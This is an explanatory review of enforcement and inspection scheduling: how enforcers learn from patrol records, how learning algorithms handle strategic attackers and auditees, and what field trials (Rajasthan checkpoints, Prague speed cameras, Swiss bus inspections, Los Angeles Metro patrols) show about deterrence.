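A greedy enforcer uses the records but patrols only when the harm it expects to prevent exceeds the cost, which happens when it estimates the probability of the risky state to be above 1,500/4,000, or 0.375. After a quiet spell, its estimate falls to 0.375. The estimate would rise if patrols stopped, so the enforcer ends up patrolling about 27 percent of the time, just enough to keep the estimate there. At that estimate, a patrol costs exactly as much as the harm it is expected to prevent, so the greedy enforcer also loses $1,500 a month on average, and its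 records save it nothing. It could save money by skipping patrols when the estimate is below 0.375, but it doesn't patrol enough to bring the estimate that low.

The best policy keeps patrolling past that point to learn more. If the enforcer waits until the estimate reaches 0.3 before cutting back, its average loss falls to about $1,420. Che and colleagues prove that the best policy beats the other two unless the violation rate is so low or so high that the right decision is obvious. Reports from witnesses or victims can also make greedy predictions useful, because a lack of reports lowers the estimate even when nobody is patrolling.

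If patrolling one neighbourhood takes officers away from another known for high crime, cutting those patrols back too soon sends too many officers to the high-crime neighbourhood. This can happen even if the predictions are unbiased.

New York City's inspections of illegally divided homes are a well-known success for prediction. After the city combined its data, the share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13 percent to more than 70 percent. The city was evidently choosing dangerous buildings to inspect, but the figure doesn't show how many others it missed.

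So far, the number of violations hasn't depended on the patrols. Now suppose people violate only if they expect officers to be there less than 30 percent of the time, and the enforcer cannot commit to a schedule. If the enforcer ignores its records, 75 percent of people with an opportunity violate in equilibrium. If it uses them greedily, the figure rises to about 82 percent, because patrols take more violations to justify when the estimate is low. The enforcer loses $1,500 a month either way. An enforcer that also patrols to learn deters more people than a greedy one and loses less. Higher fines reduce violations only for this enforcer, because the other two respond by patrolling less.

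The advantage disappears if potential violators see the same data and can make the same predictions. Commitment is worth much more in this example. If the enforcer announced that it would patrol just over 30 percent of the time, and then did so, it would end the violations for about $450 a month without needing records or secrecy.

When there are several locations, Che and colleagues suggest ranking them by the highest patrol cost at which patrolling each would still be worthwhile, counting the value of what the enforcer would learn. A quiet location moves down the list while officers watch it and can move back up after they leave. The ranking isn't always optimal, but under certain conditions it comes close when there are many locations.

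### When no inspector comes

Firms also learn from inspections and from their absence. In Lukyanov (2026), *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, a firm doesn't know whether its inspector can audit reliably. Some inspectors are short of capacity and audit at a low fixed rate. Others can raise their rate by trying harder, though even they sometimes fail to complete an audit.

Suppose a capable inspector who tries hard completes an audit in half of all years, and a constrained one in a tenth. The firm initially puts the chance that its inspector is constrained at 20 percent, so it expects an audit with probability 0.42. After five years without one, it puts the chance of a constrained inspector at about 83 percent and the probability of an audit at 0.17. A firm that complies only when this probability is above 0.2 will now violate, even if the inspector is capable and has been unlucky. Trying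 harder doesn't help, because the firm already assumes that a capable inspector tries hard.

Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap and proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to it. The proof's conditions include that the relationship ends once the inspector detects a violation. The run may have to be very long if the players are patient, and Lukyanov doesn't prove that such a run will occur. A clean audit can also interrupt the process, and in the example it would raise the expected probability to about 0.31.

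More dependable inspectors would also help. If the constrained type audited with probability 0.3 and the capable type with 0.45, the average would still start at 0.42, but five missed audits would lower it only to 0.38. An agency avoids the problem if it publishes its audit probability and firms trust the agency, because firms then have no reason to draw conclusions from a missed audit.

A long relationship without a detected violation can mislead outsiders in a similar way. Among firms that would violate if it were profitable, those with constrained inspectors are more likely to go undetected. An analyst who sees only that a firm has never been caught cannot tell whether it passed its audits or the audits never took place.

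### Learning round by round

An enforcer can also start without a reliable model and adjust its schedule as responses come in. Researchers judge learning methods by their regret, which is the total payoff of the best fixed schedule, chosen with hindsight, minus the method's expected total payoff. If the enforcer would have sold 166.7 permits a day under the best fixed schedule but sold 161.4, its regret after 100 days is 530 permits. A method is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

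Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, study a defender who announces a new schedule every round. An attacker sees it and strikes the target that suits him best. Each attacker belongs to one of k known types, and they can arrive in any order, even one chosen to hurt the defender. For T rounds and n targets, regret grows no faster than

√(T × n² × k × log(nk))

if the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards, and no faster than

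T^(2/3) × n × k × (log(nk))^(1/3)

if it sees only which target he struck. To halve the average regret, the defender needs four times as many rounds in the first case and eight times as many in the second.

The method works because the defender's payoff changes linearly with the schedule until some type of attacker switches targets. The best fixed schedule therefore lies at, or very close to, a corner where such switches meet, so the defender only has to consider a finite list of schedules. If it knows the attackers' types, it can calculate the payoff each schedule on the list would have given and favour those that would have done well. If it sees only which targets are attacked, it uses a few rounds in each block of time to test schedules. As few as k tests are enough to estimate how often each group of types appears, and from that the payoff of every schedule on the list.

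The list can be too long to search. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, offer a faster method that also applies to these security games. They also prove that, if a widely believed conjecture about computing is true, no fast method can achieve low regret where even a close approximation to the best choice is hard to compute. This result does not rule out fast learning for car parks, where the best schedule is hard to find exactly but easy to approximate.

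Later work reduced the regret for a defender with limited information. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers games where several attackers may come in each round, and where both their number and how many targets each one strikes can change. The defender sees only the total number of attacks on each target. Regret still grows only in proportion to √T, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate in general.

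It also warns against simply choosing the schedule that would have done best so far. In a simpler example, a guard protects whichever of two targets has been attacked more often, or the first if they are tied. An attacker who knows this alternates between the targets, starting with the second. The guard is always in the wrong place, while one who never left the first target would have stopped half the attacks. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and more data don't help.

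The remedy is for the guard to add random noise to the past counts before choosing where to go. When the counts are close, the attacker can no longer predict the choice. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) also combines past observations with random noise.

### Users who try to mislead the enforcer

Audits that respond to past findings are easy to defeat if those being audited know when they will happen. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to a regulator in 12 rounds, as online platforms do under European law. It tests five ways of misreporting against five audit policies.

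Under one policy, the enforcer audits every fourth round until it finds a large enough error, then audits every round. A company that knows the schedule reports honestly in the audited rounds and overstates its figure by 5 percentage points in the others. The audits find nothing, so the enforcer never begins auditing every round.

As with parking inspections, random audits help only if the regulator keeps the choice of rounds secret. Suppose the regulator audits four of 12 rounds at random and the company misreports in eight. The chance that all four audits fall on honest rounds is 1 in 495.

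The company can also hide an error by basing its report on less data. For a reported figure of 40 percent, the benchmark's statistical test accepts an error of up to about 3 points with a sample of 1,000, but nearly 10 points with a sample of 100. Auditing every round wouldn't catch a 5-point overstatement based on the smaller sample, but a minimum sample size would. Burnat and Davidson simulate fixed strategies and don't model what companies gain from misreporting, so their results show which tricks an audit policy can miss, but not how often companies would use them.

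Methods that learn from people's choices usually assume the choices are sincere. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) drops this assumption for security games. An attacker can respond to every schedule as a different type would. The records then fit the wrong type perfectly, and the defender settles on a schedule that suits the attacker.

The same trick could work at a car park with 9-dollar permits and a 45-dollar fine. Suppose the enforcer tries an inspection probability of 0.25 for 20 days, and all 100 drivers skip the permit to pretend they have a higher threshold. This costs each driver an average of $2.25 a day, or $45 in total. If the enforcer then stops inspecting the car park, each driver saves $9 a day and recovers the loss in five days.

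But each driver would do better to buy a permit during the trial and let the other 99 pretend, since buying saves him $2.25 a day and hardly changes the record. Deception is therefore a greater danger from a single attacker or a delivery company with many vans than from separate commuters.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a long-lived user who accepts worse results now to mislead the learner and gain later. It reduces the problem to robust learning, which tolerates some misleading responses. An enforcer can also make deception less attractive by reacting slowly to new records, because the user then has to pretend for longer before benefiting.

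Attackers' memory also complicates the definition of regret. The usual comparison assumes that the same attackers would have arrived under any schedule. But a hospital employee who looks at patients' files without permission may stop for a while after a colleague is caught, so a different audit schedule would have produced different violations. In *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, Blocki, Datta and colleagues (2018) therefore let the imagined opponent react to the alternative schedule, but only within a window of k rounds. This suits temporary staff, or tourists on a road with speed checks. Some methods drive this form of regret towards zero, but for windows of one round or more, none is fast unless the same kind of conjecture is false. No such method exists for opponents who never forget.

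### From attackers to drivers

Searching a short list of schedules also works for parking, and it is simpler there because each driver looks at only one car park. If all drivers there share one fixed threshold, the enforcer can try an inspection probability of 0.5, then 0.25 if they pay or 0.75 if they don't, and keep halving the range. Seven trials locate the threshold to within 0.01.

Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee low average regret if attackers can be of any type. This need not apply to permit sales, where rounding every inspection probability up to the next whole percentage point never loses a sale and requires at most 0.01 of an extra inspector per car park. With that extra staffing, a finite list of schedules can do as well as any other schedule. Rounding gives no such guarantee in a security game, because slightly more protection at one target can send the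 attacker to another.

Balcan and colleagues also assume that the defender sees every attack, including those on unguarded targets, but a parking officer sees unpaid cars only where he goes. An enforcer that wants permit sales can instead use its daily sales figures for each car park, which it has whether or not it inspects there. An enforcer trying to stop queue-jumping has no such figure and needs cameras, passenger complaints or occasional visits to every stand.

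The learning methods assume that users know the current schedule, which is the hardest assumption to carry over. These methods choose a new schedule at random every round, and attackers respond to the one chosen. Drivers who learn only from experience would notice only the average of these schedules, so the enforcer could learn little about any one of them from the drivers' choices. The enforcer would have to publish each new probability at the gate or keep it in place until drivers had noticed. If that took 40 working days, the seven trials would last 280 working days, which is more than a year.

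## Do people respond to inspections as the model says, and have such schedules worked?

Inspection schedules computed from a game depend on a forecast of how people will react to the chance of an inspection. Several good field studies bear on whether that forecast is right, but only one small trial, in Los Angeles in 2013, has compared such a schedule with another in practice.

### Does more inspection produce more compliance?

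Suburban trains in Zurich ran without attendants from 1993, with only occasional ticket checks. In June 2003, a new programme put attendants on every train after 9 p.m., who checked all passengers. Killias, Scheidegger and Nordenson (2009), in *Effects of Increasing the Certainty of Punishment*, found that fare-dodging fell substantially and stayed lower, but that beyond a certain level, more checks made no further difference. Some passengers apparently travel without a ticket even when a check is almost certain, like the drivers in the Stanford study whose threshold is above 1. The programme did not assign attendants to trains at random, so other changes at the time may explain part of the fall.

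A randomised trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan gives stronger evidence. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a crackdown on drunk driving that the researchers worked on with the state police. It covered 40 police stations in 2010 and 183 in 2011. Randomly chosen stations set up checkpoints on one to three evenings a week for one to three months, while the control stations carried on as before. Drivers there had almost never met a sobriety check. Surveyors visited control stations on 925 nights and saw a police checkpoint on seven.

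Over the crackdown and the following 90 days, night accidents fell by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent compared with the control stations. Daytime accidents, which the evening checkpoints should not have affected, did not change significantly. Accidents are also a good measure because the police record them across a station's whole area, not just where officers stand.

People also respond to price in the direction the model predicts. A higher fare increases the gain from evasion, which raises the threshold probability of inspection needed to deter it. *Visible or Covert?* cites research finding that a 10 percent rise in bus fares in Santiago, Chile, raised evasion by 2 percentage points.

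### Do people know the risk?

The model assumes that users know the inspection probability exactly, in which case getting caught would teach them nothing about it. Dušek and Traxler (2022), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, tested this with speed-camera records that follow more than a million cars over several years. The cameras were in a suburb of Prague, where a past ticket did not make the next offence more expensive, so a fully informed driver would have no reason to slow down after getting one.

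One study compared cars just above the speed that triggers a ticket with cars just below it, which should be alike in every other way, and also followed cars before and after a ticket. Both methods showed a strong response to getting a ticket. The speeding rate fell by a third, re-offending fell by 70 percent, and drivers had not slipped back two years later.

The size of the fine mattered much less. Traxler says in Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers* that a 35-euro fine improved behaviour as much as a 70-euro one. Both groups faced the same fines in future and differed only in what they had just paid, so this doesn't show that doubling the fine for everyone would achieve nothing.

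Kaila (2024), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, also rejects the assumption that drivers are fully informed, but finds that the size of the fine matters. Fines in that study jump at a certain speed, yet drivers did not cluster just below it. They may not have known about the jump, or they may have known and found it too much trouble to adjust. If they had known, receiving the larger fine would have taught them nothing, and they would have driven as before. But drivers did react to larger fines, which suggests they had not known about the jump. Kaila shows that Becker's model can account for the findings if drivers misjudge the punishment and learn from experience.

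The evidence supports a version of the model in which people respond to the risk they perceive, and contradicts one in which they know the true risk. Parking enforcers should be careful about applying the Prague figures, because a speed camera measures every car that passes, so a driver who gets one ticket learns something lasting about that road. A driver ticketed by an officer who comes one day in ten learns much less about the risk of a ticket the next day.

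Beliefs also change which schedule is best. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model in which drivers learn about a road only by using it. They estimated that drivers in Rajasthan at first had hardly any idea how often the police would check the most popular road, and so learned quickly. Given those beliefs, the best campaign in their simulations lasted 100 days, long enough to convince drivers that the police were checking every road. If drivers had known the police's strategy from the start, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days and put 90 percent of checkpoints on the most popular road.

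### Do people avoid the inspectors?

In the parking model, inspecting one location changes behaviour only there. The Rajasthan trial tested this directly by varying where the checkpoints went. Each police chief ranked the three best spots for catching drunk drivers. Some stations always used the top spot, while others rotated among all three on random days.

At the rotating stations, night accidents fell by 35 percent and night deaths by 36 percent, although the figure for deaths is statistically weak. The fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. A control station has about one night accident a month, so rotation prevented roughly one per station every three months. The paper's abstract attributes the 17 and 25 percent figures to rotation, but in the results those figures are for all treated stations together.

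Drivers seem to have gone around the fixed checkpoints. The more often the police used the same spot, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there per night, while that number stayed steady where checkpoints rotated. Fewer vehicles overall passed the checkpoints, and drunk drivers make up only 2 or 3 percent of traffic, so sober drivers must have been avoiding the police as well.

According to a review that Banerjee and colleagues cite, alcohol plays a part in 8 to 29 percent of accidents in low- and middle-income countries. The share is presumably higher at night, but some of the 35 percent fall may still have come from sober drivers who stayed at home or travelled earlier.

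Inspections can also deter people at places and times without inspections. On the last night of the trial, the police in every area were supposed to set up a checkpoint at the second-best spot, but only 60 percent of stations did. Stations that had previously used only the top spot caught 32 percent fewer drunk drivers at the second-best spot than control stations did, although this effect wore off after about 39 days. Killias and colleagues found a similar effect in Zurich, where evening checks also reduced fare-dodging during the day.

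Inspecting one place can therefore raise or lower evasion elsewhere, because some people move to an unchecked place and others take the check as a warning about the rest. An enforcer that treats its car parks as separate could overestimate or underestimate what its inspections achieve, and it would need data from the uninspected car parks to know which.

### What uniforms do to the record

Passengers can avoid inspectors only if they recognise them. *Visible or Covert?* therefore studies avoidance by comparing uniformed and plain-clothes inspections on the regional buses of PostAuto, a Swiss operator. It covers 178,686 inspections from 2025, most by inspectors in plain clothes. Bus lines with uniformed checks differed from the others in population, ticket types and much else, so the researchers used a machine-learning method that compares the two kinds of inspection in similar circumstances.

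Inspectors in uniform caught 0.156 fewer fare evaders per hour than those out of uniform, about a quarter of the average of 0.6. The comparison was not randomised, and fewer than 7 percent of the observations involved uniforms. Still, when the researchers sorted the observations into five groups, the estimate was negative in all five, though close to zero in one.

The missing evaders either bought a ticket when they saw the uniform or got off the bus. Only the first group complied, and inspection records don't distinguish the two groups. The researchers found no significant difference in how many passengers the two kinds of inspector checked per hour, but even if all the missing evaders had got off, that number would have fallen by only 0.156, which is too little to detect.

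Inspectors in plain clothes bring in about 15 Swiss francs more per hour than those in uniform, so they suit an operator that wants fines. The study recommends plain clothes in 92 percent of the situations it covers, but that recommendation is based on maximising detections. An operator that wants people to buy tickets might take the same numbers as a reason to use uniforms, especially if seeing a uniform also affects later trips, which the study did not measure.

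### Why half of metered time goes unpaid

San Francisco's parking meters show that real payment can be far from the model's all-or-nothing choice. In 2011 the city began a pilot programme that adjusted meter prices to demand. Official evaluations found that the pricing worked best where drivers paid for at least 85 percent of the time they parked, but on average they paid for only about half. McAndrews and Li (2017), in *Testing Irrationality in Metered Parking Payment Compliance*, report that before the pilot the unpaid share ranged from 32 percent in the Marina district to 68 percent downtown. In Seattle the unpaid share averaged 31 percent.

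The figure is a share of time, not of drivers, so it would also be half if every driver paid for one hour and stayed for two. It therefore combines people who never pay with people who misjudged how long they would stay.

Drivers may skip the meter because it is cheaper. McAndrews and Li doubt this, because San Francisco's drivers paid $88.3 million in parking citations in 2015 and only $53.7 million in meter fees. These totals alone don't show that skipping the meter costs more, because citations also cover violations like blocking a driveway, and McAndrews and Li do not give the split. If half of metered time across the city went unpaid, the unpaid half was also worth about $53.7 million. Not paying would then have cost drivers more than paying only if at least 61 percent of the citation money came from unpaid meters. McAndrews and Li's paper is a plan for a study in Denver, so it does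 not test their hypothesis that drivers lose by not paying.

Why drivers don't pay matters more to an enforcer than how often they don't. Drivers who underestimate the risk should start paying after a ticket or two, just as the speeding drivers near Prague slowed down after theirs. Publishing the inspection rate might persuade drivers who underestimate the risk sooner. Drivers who skip the meter out of habit may take longer to respond to tickets or a published rate. Those who forget, or whose meetings run over, will pay more fines if inspections increase but won't buy much more parking time. A city could tell these groups apart by changing inspection rates on some streets and tracking payments, which the meters already record.

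Inspections may also change how honest people are, whereas the model has some people who always pay, whatever the inspectors do. Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2021), in *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, gave bus passengers in Lyon the chance to claim a 5-euro note that was not theirs. A third of those with a validated ticket took it, but the share rose to half if inspectors had just checked the bus. One explanation is that seeing inspectors makes people think cheating is common. The study is a reason to watch for side effects, but it is not evidence that inspections backfire, because it did not look at whether these passengers later dodged fares.

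### Why ticket counts do not measure deterrence

A ticket shows that an officer caught someone whom the chance of a ticket had failed to deter. An enforcer that judged its schedules by tickets per patrol would reject any schedule that made everyone buy a permit, because officers would find no violations.

Fewer citations don't prove success either, because violators may have moved elsewhere. In Rajasthan, arrests fell over time at fixed checkpoints but held steady at rotating ones. Yet the rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by a third, while the fixed ones had no significant effect on accidents. Anyone who saw only the arrest figures could easily have chosen the fixed checkpoints. To measure deterrence, an enforcer needs an outcome that does not depend on where its officers go, such as accidents, ticket sales or a survey of randomly chosen passengers.

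### The first patrols in Los Angeles

On 4 and 5 January 2012, the Los Angeles sheriff's department first tried the TRUSTS schedules, which randomise patrols across a rail timetable. One unit patrolled the Red Line for about four hours each day. Yin and colleagues report that officers checked 851 passengers, cited 41 for fare evasion and arrested three people for felonies. The officers made every scheduled change of train or station, four on one day and five on the other.

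These patrols showed that officers could follow the schedules. They had no comparison group, so their results can't show whether another schedule would have caught more people or whether the patrols led any rider to buy a ticket.

By this count, inspectors checked about 1.8 passengers a minute, while the simulations in the same paper use a rate of 10. At the slower rate, one four-hour patrol a day on the Red Line brings the average expected fine to 28 cents, compared with a fare of $1.50. Making the average rider as well off paying as not would take more than five such patrols a day.

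### The 2013 comparison

The later trial ran on the Blue Line for 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Delle Fave and colleagues gave a team of two officers a smartphone with one of two kinds of schedule. Game-based schedules came from the method that plans for delays. The others were made by picking each move at random, with equal probability, from the trains and stations the officers could go to next. The officers did not know which kind they had.

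Each patrol lasted up to two hours. Patrols totaled 855 minutes with the game-based schedules and 765 minutes with the random ones. The first five rows of the table show averages per 30 minutes or rates based on them, and the last two show totals for the trial.

| | Game-based schedule | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Passengers caught without a valid ticket | 15.5 | 9.6 |
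| Warnings | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Citations | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Caught per 100 checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| Interruptions | 18 | 16 |
| Changes of plan by officers' choice | 0 | 8 |

The game-based schedules caught about 60 percent more evaders than the random ones, a statistically significant difference. Nearly all of the increase came from checking more people, since the share of those checked who were caught was almost the same. The game-based method uses passenger counts to send officers where the trains are full, while the random schedules don't use those counts. A simple rule that sent officers to the busiest stations might have done as well in a trial this short. Delle Fave and colleagues raise this possibility but had no time to test it, and they point out that riders would eventually learn the pattern.

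The random schedule was also a weak baseline. Before TRUSTS, people at the sheriff's department drew up the patrols, and the trial did not test their schedules. However, officers could improve on the random schedule by moving to a better spot whenever they thought the current one was useless. They did so on eight of the ten days with random schedules but never with the game-based ones.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests, because the test treats each half-hour as a separate observation even though half-hours on the same day share the same officers and schedule. With 21 days of patrols, chance differences between days or teams could have affected the result. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the schedules alternated weekly or daily.

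The interruptions give firmer support to the method's instructions for handling delays. Officers had to stop to issue a citation or help someone on 18 of the 21 days, for 12 minutes on average. A schedule without these instructions would have broken down on most of those days. The department had already seen that happen and refused to test such schedules again, so the trial could not measure how much the new instructions helped.

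Two-thirds of the people caught got only a warning. The full fine was 200 dollars, and the simulations used 100 to allow for warnings. If only a third of the evaders caught pay the fine, the average penalty is closer to 65 dollars, which raises the inspection probability needed to deter a rider by about half.

Above all, the trial measured detection rather than how riders responded to the patrols. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that riders had little chance to learn the schedule, since patrols lasted at most two hours and ran on only 21 weekdays. They proposed a trial of about a year to see how riders would respond, but said that security agencies usually avoid long experiments because they interfere with daily work.

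### Since 2013

No later controlled trial, including in 2025 and 2026, seems to have tested a game-based inspection schedule in public transport or parking. The gains at Stanford are simulated. For his 2025 thesis, Yahyaei used real car parks in Montreal but computed drivers' responses instead of observing them. The PostAuto study compared what inspectors wore rather than where they were scheduled to go.

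The Rajasthan trial comes closest to filling the gap, because it randomised two ways of placing the same number of checkpoints and measured the harm they were meant to prevent. However, its rotation used an equal random draw among three roads, rather than probabilities calculated from a game. The trial supports unpredictable inspections where people can change their route. Neither trial measured whether the calculated probabilities in a Stackelberg schedule would deter more people than an equal draw.
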